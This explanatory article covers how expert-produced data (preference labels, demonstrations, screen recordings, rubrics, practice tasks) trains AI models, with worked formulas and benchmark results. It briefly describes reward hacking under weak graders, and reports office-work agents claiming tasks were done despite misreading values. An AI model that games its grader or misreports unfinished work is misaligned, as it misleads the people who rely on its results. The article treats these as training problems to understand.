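# Expert Training Data for AI Beyond Preference Ratings

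## From rating answers to recording work

Expert training data is material that trained professionals produce to teach AI models to do their kind of work. It includes finished documents, recordings of people at their computers, judgments of single steps in a solution, written critiques, scoring criteria and practice tasks. Most of these models are large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This gives them broad knowledge but does not by itself make them follow instructions, so developers train them further on smaller sets of data that people have written or judged.

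The best-known data of this second kind is the preference label, which records which of two or more model answers a person prefers. Preference labels helped turn text predictors into usable assistants, and companies still collect them. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly turned to professionals who supply the work itself or ways to check it.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers to requests. An expert writes each answer, called a demonstration, though in much published research a stronger AI model, the teacher model, writes it instead. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability it gives to each successive piece of the written answer. One good example of a task is enough to train on. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch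 AI, report that the method suits tasks where good examples are easy to produce but reliable scoring is hard to build.

A reward model is a second model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on a limited set of human preference labels, and it can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

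In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, usually several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a reward model, a program that runs tests, or a language model given a list of criteria. Many current algorithms compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Nobody has to write out the right answer, but a weak grader can lead to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

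### What a preference label contains

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons of any sort. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, rewrites each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. The share is then e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies to pairs of model answers:

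P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives answer A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

The program trains the reward model on labelled pairs. For each pair, it calculates the probability that the current scores give to the person's choice and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the error is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the error is 1.31, and the program adjusts the weights more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression on differences in score. The formula uses only these differences, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to every score leaves the error unchanged.

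The technique is older than chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated agent and picked the better one. They could also mark the two as equal or as impossible to compare. The researchers discarded pairs that raters couldn't compare. They also assumed that a rater has some constant chance of making a mistake, however obvious the right choice is.

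A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. When one answer is so much better that nine in ten raters would choose it, the average falls to about 0.47 bits.

Preference labels also record only a rater's response to answers the model has already given. If two answers to a tax question rely on the same outdated rule, the rater can still prefer one, but the label will not include the correct rule. The label also does not show whether the rater preferred an answer for its clearer prose, better figure or shorter length. It does not record how a professional would approach the question either.

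Richer feedback is not always better for training. *When Less Is More* (2025) compares plain two-way choices with graded ones such as "strongly prefer" and "slightly prefer". Although the graded answers look more informative, reducing them to two-way choices can significantly improve the estimate of the true ranking. In *LILO* (2025), by contrast, a decision-maker guided a search for good solutions, and a single statement in ordinary language could do better than 8 to 16 pairwise choices, especially early in the search. These tests measured success against a known scoring function, which professional work seldom has, so they support written feedback from experts only by analogy.

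### InstructGPT and what changed after it

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined all three methods to turn OpenAI's text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the human work through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them on how well they spotted sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own and how well they answered delicate requests, but not on their profession.

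The contractors began by writing demonstrations. The training set paired demonstrations with 12,725 prompts, of which contractors had written 11,295 and customers 1,430. That total overstates the amount of new writing, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by sampling different sets of worked examples. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens (words or fragments of words) on the contractors' prompts and 88 on the customers'.

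Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the reward model learned from between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The pairs overlap heavily, though. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could carry.

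The model was then trained by reinforcement learning on 31,144 customer prompts without human labels. The reward model scored its answers, and a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model limited how far training could exploit the reward model's mistakes. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Demonstrations alone had already improved the answers considerably, and the comparisons improved them further. The labels were noisy. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of choices, and reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by contractors whose labels were not in their training data.

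People wrote finished answers for InstructGPT before anyone ranked a pair, so the later demand for recorded work changed the balance between two existing methods. The tasks also became longer and required more expertise. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to make training data, gives the industry's version of this history in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. In his account, a crowdsourcing era began in 2020, when annotators supplied example answers and picked the responses they preferred. He says demand moved around 2024 to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who build tasks and scoring criteria, and that some of those tasks take a person up to a month. Foody sells the newer product, which gives him a reason to emphasize the difference between the two periods, but he still describes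 a use for preference labels in checking whether an automatic grader scores attempts the way people would.

The shift happened partly because a program can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes how Katya (a pseudonym), who had worked in content marketing, did both the new kind of job and the old. She joined a Mercor project with several hundred others, who wrote requests that a user might make, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. The client cancelled the project within days, and Katya's next job from Mercor was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

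### One reconciliation, several kinds of data

An accountant reconciling a quarter's accounts compares two records of the same money and explains every difference. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026), a test of AI models that Mercor built with the finance-software company Ramp, includes a task of this kind. It is set in a fictional Philadelphia law firm at the end of the fourth quarter, in December. The firm sometimes pays costs on a client's behalf. It should record the payments it expects to recover as an asset and the others as ordinary expenses. The accountant must match the ledger of these payments to the firm's main accounts and find anything recorded in the wrong place.

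The task contains a planted error: $23,500 of fees for contract attorneys, which someone has booked as an expense when they belong among the recoverable costs. The totals do not reveal it. The ledger and the main accounts both show a balance of zero, so they agree. From this one job an AI developer could collect several kinds of data:

| Kind of data | What it would hold here | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
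| Preference label | Which of two model-written reconciliations the accountant prefers | Fitting a reward model |
| Deliverable | The finished reconciliation, with the $23,500 in the right account | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Process trace | Screen video, clicks, drafts and spoken reasoning, including the moment the accountant opens the document that governs these fees | Teaching a model to imitate the sequence of actions |
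| Step labels | "Matches the two balances": correct. "Concludes from the zero balance that nothing needs correcting": wrong | Training a model to judge steps |
| Critique | A note that the fees are in the wrong account, why they belong elsewhere and how to move them | Training a model to find faults and revise its work |
| Rubric | 24 pass-or-fail criteria, one of which requires the figure $23,500.00 | Scoring attempts in reinforcement learning |
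| Practice task | The request, the firm's files, working software and a grader | Reinforcement learning |

The published task includes real versions of the last two. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists 90 files for the law firm, among them bank statements, contract attorneys' invoices and a year of accounting entries. The model receives the request without a list of files and must find the evidence itself. Every task in the test also has a reference answer, written by an expert, that meets all the task's criteria. This answer is a deliverable in this sense. Most of the companies' files are synthetic, made to experts' specifications and reviewed by them.

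There is also a trajectory, a record of the actions from start to finish, but a model produced it, not an accountant. In 19 turns, Muse Spark 1.1 matched the balances and caught a $2,950 labelling slip but missed the $23,500, meeting 11 of the 24 criteria. The rubric covers only the final answer, so the score does not show where the model went wrong. Benchek and colleagues had to read the trajectory to find out. The model had fetched the relevant bills but had not opened the addendum that specifies how the firm treats such costs, and it then took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. Their diagnosis serves much the same purpose as an expert critique, and it could also be split into labels for individual steps.

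A recording of a competent accountant would show the missing action directly, though perhaps not the reason for it. Oderinwale argues in *Automation's appetite for human traces* that much expertise is so habitual that experts struggle to put it into words, and that they can only partly reconstruct their judgment when asked. On this view, a useful record has to capture actions in enough detail to keep their context, but not so many keystrokes that the context is obscured, and someone still has to infer the intention behind the actions.

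The same test shows roughly how the human work has changed since 2022. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, made its 160 tasks. About as many contractors covered tens of thousands of prompts for InstructGPT. The comparison is only indicative, because InstructGPT's prompts were used for training. But according to Barber and Denain, developers use tasks like the accounting ones for training as well as testing, both in reinforcement learning and as a source of worked examples for fine-tuning.

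### Buyers and sellers in late 2026

Barber and Denain name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as older suppliers of human-labelled data that now also sell practice tasks, as do newer specialist firms. AI developers also build tasks in-house, and software companies help build tasks around their own products. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. By November, the buyers also included developers of open models, companies that build products on other firms' models, and Fortune 500 companies, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also seeking Chinese model developers as clients. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, but The Star's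 *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors a day.

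## Learning from finished work and worked solutions

Some of what the data companies sell is finished work, such as a reconciliation, a contract, or a solved problem. The simplest way to use it is to train the model to copy it.

### The imitation loss

An expert either writes an example for the purpose or hands over a document from an earlier job. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of each token in it. The error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the expert actually wrote, and the loss is the sum, or the average, of these errors:

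loss = −[log p(token 1 | request) + log p(token 2 | request, token 1) + …]

If the model gives the expert's token a probability of 90%, the error is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.61. After the update, the model also gives a higher probability to similar text in similar situations.

The formula gives every token the same weight. In the law firm's reconciliation, the word "therefore" counts as much as a token in the figure $23,500, although only the figure determines whether the work is right. During training, the model also predicts each token from the expert's preceding text, but in use it must continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

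The same loss works for a trajectory, where the expert's tokens include actions, such as opening a file or running a calculation, with the software's replies in between. *PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The model reads the replies, but the loss covers only the reasoning and actions, because the software will supply the replies when the model is in use.

### How small errors add up

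Suppose a model departs from what the expert would do on 2% of steps, and each mistake is independent. Its chance of finishing a 50-step task without a mistake is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For 100 steps, the chance is about 13%.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the model stays 98% reliable after a mistake. Demonstrations mostly show the situations that experts get into. An accountant who never books a fee to the wrong account leaves no example of how to continue after that mistake. If the model never recovers, so that every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it gets about 19 of the 50 steps wrong on average, compared with one if mistakes were independent.

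Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result for a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. If ε is the model's chance of a mistake in the situations the expert meets, then

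model's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The formula squares T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to mistakes at up to T steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, a model that never recovers gets on average 1.3 steps wrong out of 50 and 4.9 out of 100, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. The formula gives an upper limit rather than a prediction, and at a 2% error rate over 50 steps, that limit is all 50 steps wrong.

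Ross and colleagues' answer was an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The data then includes what happens after the model's own mistakes. The guarantee changes from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length. When one wrong action ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. In tests by Ross and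 colleagues, DAgger beat earlier methods on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

For professional work, this would require experts to come back every round, look at a half-finished and possibly broken workbook, and say what to do next. Handing over a batch of files once would not be enough.

Later theory is divided on how much this matters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) is more encouraging about plain imitation. It analyses the logarithmic loss described above, whereas earlier work had mostly counted wrong actions. It finds that the shortfall grows only in proportion to length under three conditions: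 the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model uses the same weights at every step, and the model can represent what the expert does.

Language models meet the second condition. Professionals probably don't meet the first, since two good accountants may make the same checks in a different order, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices vary. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation did no worse on longer tasks once they put the rewards on a common scale, though the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. Quadratic growth is therefore best read as a worst case, but the 36% follows from just a small error rate and a long task.

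### Why written solutions are hard to copy

Experts write for readers who can fill in gaps. A mathematician writes "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and gives the roots, because any reader who has got that far can do the algebra. A language model works out its answer in the text it produces, so it may need the skipped steps. Training on solutions without them teaches it to jump to results it has not derived. Polished solutions also leave out the false starts and corrections that models trained to reason at length depend on.

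*Shape of Thought* (2025) tested models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. The models often performed better after training on reasoning written by a model than on correct reasoning written by people, even when every model-written example ended in a wrong answer. Paraphrasing the human reasoning to look more like the model's own output improved results. Performance fell steadily as the researchers introduced more errors into the examples, so correctness still mattered.

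*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents a two-step method, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), intended to keep the expert's ideas while changing how they are expressed.

In the first, a frozen copy of the model reads the expert's solution and rewrites it as if solving the problem for the first time, with every derivation spelled out. The rewritten solutions are on average about four times as long as the originals. Models trained to reason at length kept referring to the solution they had been shown, so the researchers used a different procedure for them. The ordinary model, which can't see the solution, proposes each token. The copy that can see the solution accepts any token to which it gives a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise substitutes its own. The researchers kept only the first 256 tokens of each of these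 texts.

The rewriting brings a new problem. A model that already knows where a derivation should end will sometimes force it to come out right. The second step tries to keep such shortcuts out of training by adding another frozen copy, which sees only a list of the solution's intermediate results and, where there is one, the final answer. With so little to go on, this copy tends to leap from one result to the next. Training pulls the model towards the copy that saw the full solution and pushes it, with a tenth of the weight, away from the copy that saw only the results:

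loss = D(model, full-solution copy) − 0.1 × D(model, results-only copy)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, summed over the tokens.

Mendes and colleagues assembled two small sets of human solutions. One has 417 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, with solutions from a community wiki. They kept only problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had failed in all 32 attempts. The other has 669 olympiad proofs written by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the small model, after training on the first set, solved in one attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts.

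| Test | Attempts | Before training | Reinforcement learning on the same problems | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 1 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| | 128 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| | 128 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| | 128 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

Training the model to simply imitate the human solutions made it worse than before training, as did training it on explanations it wrote itself from the final answer alone. Combining the human ideas with the model's own style helped.

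However, almost all of the gains are in the 128-attempt rows. With a single attempt, DAIL's results are flat or slightly lower. A model that finds the right answer somewhere in 128 attempts is useful when a program can identify that answer, but much less useful to someone who needs one correct tax return. For the reasoning models trained on Chen's proofs, part of the benefit was efficiency, since they reached about the same 128-attempt scores with half as many tokens.

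Two further results limit how far these findings apply to professional work. DAIL did not improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model much weaker at mathematics. When Mendes and colleagues applied the method to HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the total score stayed at 0.16. The model took better account of context but followed instructions less well.

### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

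A model trained with the imitation loss learns what the expert did, but not which alternatives would have been mistakes. It can also become limited to one approach when several would work. In Du and colleagues' tests of tool use, plain imitation of example traces lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 25.9 to 22.7. Their method, which combines the traces with reinforcement learning and gradually relaxes the imitation, raised it to 35.8.

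A demonstration can supply the missing contrast if it is paired with something the model produced. DITTO, which Omar Shaikh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with fewer than ten examples from one person. It assumes that the person's text is better than the model's attempts at the same task, including those from earlier in training, and uses this assumption to create preference pairs without anyone rating the outputs. The assumption is reasonable when the goal is to match one person's way of writing, but riskier when the model might do the task better than the person did.

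*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) applies the idea to single steps of a trajectory. At each point where the expert acted, the current model generates four actions. The program discards any equivalent to the expert's decision and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected option. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. An action's score is the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under a frozen earlier version. The program adds half the ordinary imitation loss to keep the expert's action from losing probability along with the rejected one.

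On the retail part of τ-bench, where a model acts as a shop's customer-service agent for a simulated customer, a 9-billion-parameter model completed 21.7% of tasks after plain imitation and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. Online reinforcement learning, in which the model plays out whole conversations during training, reached 40.0%. Each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as an imitation step, while an Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

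Chen and Yuille also render each demonstration in several formats, for instance with the tools renamed, so that the model can't succeed by memorizing a layout. On StableToolBench, a test of calling software tools, this reformatting alone raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the preference pairs added another 7.5 points. On τ-bench, reformatting added only about 2 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, while the preference pairs added nearly 18. The model first had to be trained by ordinary imitation. Without that step, it produced actions that the software could not read, and its accuracy on StableToolBench was zero.

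The expert actions in these tests came from public datasets, so the results do not measure what newly commissioned work from professionals would add. The method samples the model's likely mistake at each step but, unlike DAgger, never continues from that mistake, so the training data still covers only situations that the expert reached. Some of the reformatted examples do include an earlier error and its correction, which gives the model a little practice at recovering.

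### Investors' labels at Bridgewater

In June 2026, the investment manager Bridgewater published *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* on the website of Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service it had used. The paper describes a model built to reproduce the judgments of Bridgewater's investors on six document-sorting tasks that its analysts do every day, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor in US markets.

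Leading general models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by the firm's experts raised them to the mid-70s, and the best reached 78.2%. The experts could not put the rest of their judgment into words, so the firm turned to labels.

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not investors, and many of the labels were wrong. To save its investors' time, it trained a model on these labels and then tested the model on the same examples. Where the model disagreed with a label, either the case was hard or the label was wrong, and Bridgewater sent only those cases to the investors. However, if the vendors' workers made the same mistake consistently, the model could learn it and agree with their labels, and the investors would never see those cases.

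The firm used reinforcement learning rather than imitation to train an open model, Qwen3-235B, on the corrected labels. The model scored 84.7% on held-out examples and made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best general model tested, at about a fourteenth of the running cost per task.

Bridgewater is reporting on its own product, and both the labels and the test questions reflect its investors' taste. The general models received only instructions, while the firm's model trained on the labels. Bridgewater says a model trained on the uncorrected labels did poorly but gives no score for it, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the investors' corrections. The comparison also predates the current leading models; the newest model Bridgewater names is GPT 5.4.

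### Teacher models in place of people

Bridgewater used its experts sparingly, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used none for the demonstrations in *WorkFactory*. They built 112,686 office tasks covering 612 occupations and had a teacher model, GLM-5.3, carry them out. A typical task is to recommend a supplier based on demand forecasts, price quotations and freight terms spread over several documents.

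Models also built the tasks. A planning model started from the intended deliverable and worked backwards to the facts it depended on. Another process found or wrote files that contained those facts but not the conclusions. A test run then exposed anything that blocked the task, such as a quotation that omitted the freight charge, and another model repaired the files without revealing the answer. In a comparison on sets of 5,000 tasks, files contradicted one another in 33% of tasks after simple planning and in 5% after the more detailed planning and repair.

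The teacher's attempts averaged 57 turns and 63 tool calls. Filters removed attempts that got stuck repeating themselves or produced no substantial deliverable. Only the longest 5% had to pass a quality check, in which a model judge compared the result with a weaker model's work. When one of the teacher's actions failed, Zeng and colleagues excluded that action from the loss but kept it in the record. Training therefore teaches the model what the teacher did after the failure without teaching it to repeat the failed action. This provides some of the recovery examples that DAgger would have to request from an expert.

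They trained three smaller models by imitation alone. The main test was GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. A model judge compared pairs of deliverables, and the results were converted into Elo ratings like those used in chess. The 35-billion-parameter model rose from 879 to 1565, and the 27-billion-parameter model from 975 to 1612. The teacher scored 1646, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the 27-billion-parameter model. All three models also improved on three other tests of office work.

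Adding tasks helped less as the task set grew. The first 5,000 tasks raised the 35-billion-parameter model's score by 447 points, and the last 35,000 or so raised it by 13. At 30,000 tasks, the choice of teacher mattered more than adding further tasks. The resulting model scored 1483 when GLM-5.3 carried out the tasks and 1248 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 did. That 235-point gap is almost three times the gain from expanding GLM-5.3's task set from 30,000 to the full number.

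Demonstrations from a stronger model, then, can provide most of the training a smaller model needs for routine office work. The process still uses human work, since WorkFactory draws its task ideas from occupational classifications, a public directory of skills and real deliverables collected from the web. The people who produced that material described the work or left examples of its results, but they did not demonstrate these tasks.

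The evidence is weaker on whether professionals would have taught the models better. Zeng and colleagues compare their models with untrained versions and with a second teacher model, but not with the same models trained on professionals' demonstrations. Automatic judging adds to the doubt because the judge had no task-specific criteria. A student model could learn a plausible error of the kind in the law firm's accounts from its teacher, and the judge could miss it.

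None of the three student models matched the teacher on any of the four tests. This shortfall is not an obstacle for a developer whose model is well behind the leaders, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy, so human experts are harder for it to replace.

The closest to a direct comparison is in mathematics, where Mendes and colleagues compared DAIL, which uses human solutions, with imitation of a much larger model, using the same number of tokens per example. With a limit of 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the model trained on the larger model's output solved 55% of problems within 128 attempts, and the one trained on human solutions solved 49%. With a limit of 512 tokens, the model trained on human solutions did better, solving 18% compared with 15%. The human solutions came close to replacing a stronger teacher, but only after the model had rewritten them in its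 own style.

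## Recording how people work at a computer

A recording of the law firm's accountant at work would show the steps that the finished reconciliation leaves out. Developers use such recordings mainly to train computer-use agents, models that operate ordinary software by processing screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how a recording becomes training data in *OpenCUA*. They built a recorder, collected a dataset called AgentNet, and trained a family of models on it.

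### From raw events to a few actions

The recorder runs in the background on a person's own computer and captures screen video and every mouse and keyboard event. It also saves the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen. Operating systems maintain this list for screen readers, programs that read the screen aloud to blind users. Afterwards the person reviews the recording, edits it if needed, describes the goal of the task and uploads the recording.

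A typical task produces thousands of events, far too many to train on efficiently, so rules merge them. Mouse movements become part of the click or drag they lead up to. Successive turns of the scroll wheel become one scroll, successive key presses become one piece of typed text, and combinations such as Ctrl+C become a single shortcut.

Suppose the accountant has already opened the entry for the contract attorneys' fees. The accountant double-clicks the account number to select it, types 1450 (in this invented example, the account for recoverable costs) and presses Ctrl+S to save. The recording would pass through these stages:

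| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw recording | Eight seconds of video and 196 events: 180 mouse positions, 4 mouse-button events and 12 key events |
| Merging | Three actions: double-click at a position, write "1450", press Ctrl+S |
| Matching | Each action paired with a screenshot from before it, then a final screenshot paired with the action "terminate: success" |
| Adding reasoning | For each step, a model's description of the screen, its reason for the action and the action in words |

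Matching actions to frames is harder than it looks. If the accountant starts to move the mouse at 2.0 seconds and double-clicks at 3.1, the pointer is already on the account number when the double-click happens. A model trained on the frame at 3.1 seconds could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be, which wouldn't help in use, when the model has to decide where to move the pointer. The program therefore starts at the moment the mouse began to move and searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame.

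Reviewers then rated every task as rejected, ok, good or excellent, based on how clear its goal was and how much variety and complexity it added. The project asked for tasks with more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five, so the invented example would have failed.

The published dataset has 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps and covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The people recorded were students, workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific and staff of annotation companies, and they chose tasks they knew how to do. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the tasks, and it labelled 12.9% as involving professional knowledge. The method could be used to record an accountant or an engineer, but most of this dataset is ordinary computer use.

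### Reasons written by a model

Wang and colleagues first trained an agent on only the screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings. It completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop. A script checks the outcome of each task. Their full method, with about the same number of recordings and a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 18.5%.

The main addition was written reasoning for every step, and a model wrote it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played three parts:

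1. As reflector, it compared the screenshots before and after each action, and judged whether the action was correct, wrong or unnecessary.
2. As generator, it read the goal, the earlier steps and the action the person took, with a red marker on the screenshot where the person had clicked. It then wrote an observation of the screen, a thought leading to the action, and a short statement of the action.
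3. As summarizer, it rewrote vague descriptions of the goal and scored the whole recording.

For the double-click in the example, the generator might write that the fees are in an expense account, that the firm expects the client to repay them, and that the account number therefore has to change. The accountant may have been thinking that, or may have been following a colleague's instruction. The generator is given the next action and writes a reason that leads to it. Wang and colleagues measured whether such reasons made the trained agent more successful, not whether they matched what the person was thinking.

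The full method also included general training text and several recent screenshots instead of one, so the reasoning does not account for the whole rise from 4.4% to 18.5%. The narrower comparisons below isolate the effects of some parts of the method. The rows used different amounts of data, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| What varied | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in the training data | Short: 11.5%. Long, with reflection on earlier steps: 15.3% |
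| Detail in the training data | Thought and action only: 13.1%. A mixture of action alone, thought with action, and all three parts: 18.5% |
| What the agent writes when in use | Action only: 16.9%. Thought and action: 18.5%. Observation, thought and action: 17.6% |

Observations slightly lowered the agents' success rate in use because they tended to describe parts of the screen unrelated to the task. But the differences in the last row are small. A gap of 1.6 points is about six tasks, and the agents' results varied a lot between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran one agent repeatedly with its random choices switched off, it completed 20.1% of tasks on a single attempt and 38.6% on at least one of 16 attempts. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date.

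More recordings also helped, even from a different operating system. Raising the number of Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 improved average performance on three tests by 125%, and one of those tests, OSWorld, runs on Ubuntu. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld, compared with 5.0% for the model it started from. Its training data also included 8,000 trajectories that other models had produced, so the improvement can't be attributed to people's recordings alone.

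### Why the recordings keep mistakes

Earlier projects had asked people for flawless demonstrations. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement so that agents could also learn to notice mistakes and recover from them.

If the accountant had first opened the wrong entry and then closed it, the reflector would mark the opening as a mistake and explain why. Training skips that step but keeps it in the history, as with the teacher model's failed actions in WorkFactory. The reasoning for the next step can then include the fact that the wrong entry is open.

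This supplies some of the recovery examples that plain imitation lacks, but it shows people's mistakes, and agents can make different ones. The trained agents sometimes repeated a click that had no effect until they ran out of steps. Few people would do that, so recordings probably contain few examples of how to stop. The agents also inserted text one character away from the right place and judged the result correct.

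### Computer-use scores in late 2026

Leading models have since far exceeded these results. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and a specialized agent system at 90.2%. People score 72.4%, according to gentic.news. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the lost points came from misreading values on the screen, and the agents usually still reported the work as done. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher at a third to a half of the cost.

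Longer jobs are still difficult for AI models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 in the original test. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* with 77.9%, but that score includes partial credit. The same model scores 41.7% when every checkpoint in a task has to pass, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026).

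Developers of the leading systems keep their training data secret, so it is unclear how much recordings of people contributed to the scores. The scores do suggest that clicking through familiar office software is no longer the main thing an agent needs to learn from people. But an agent can't learn in advance how a particular organization works. *Work2Skill* (2026) gives the example of a request to submit a reimbursement, which does not specify the internal website to use, the receipts to attach or the checks to make first. The project recorded 350 demonstrations to turn them into reusable instructions for agents. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives the agent, along with the request, a record of how someone did the same task or a closely related one, to use while it works. In both cases a single recording can be useful without thousands of others like it.

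### Continuous video and inferred actions

OpenCUA's pipeline reduces its video to about one screenshot per action, losing the pointer's path and whatever the person saw between clicks. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full video. Its VideoCUA collection has about 55 hours at 30 frames a second, covering some 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source desktop applications, including the accounting program GnuCash and the 3D-modelling program Blender. A synchronized log records mouse and keyboard events to the millisecond. The people recorded, whom Nayak and colleagues describe as experts, designed tasks they would do at work.

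The tasks average about 20 seconds each (55 hours across 10,000 tasks), so the collection has many examples of operating professional software but few of a professional job from start to finish. The reasons again come from a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote an average of 497 words for each step, including 194 of reasoning and 127 of reflection on the result.

Nayak and colleagues used 256 of the tasks to test OpenCUA's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Each model received the goal, the person's last five actions and the current screenshot, and had to predict the next action. The larger model clicked within 50 pixels of the person's click 37.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the smaller one. Accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 73.3% across applications.

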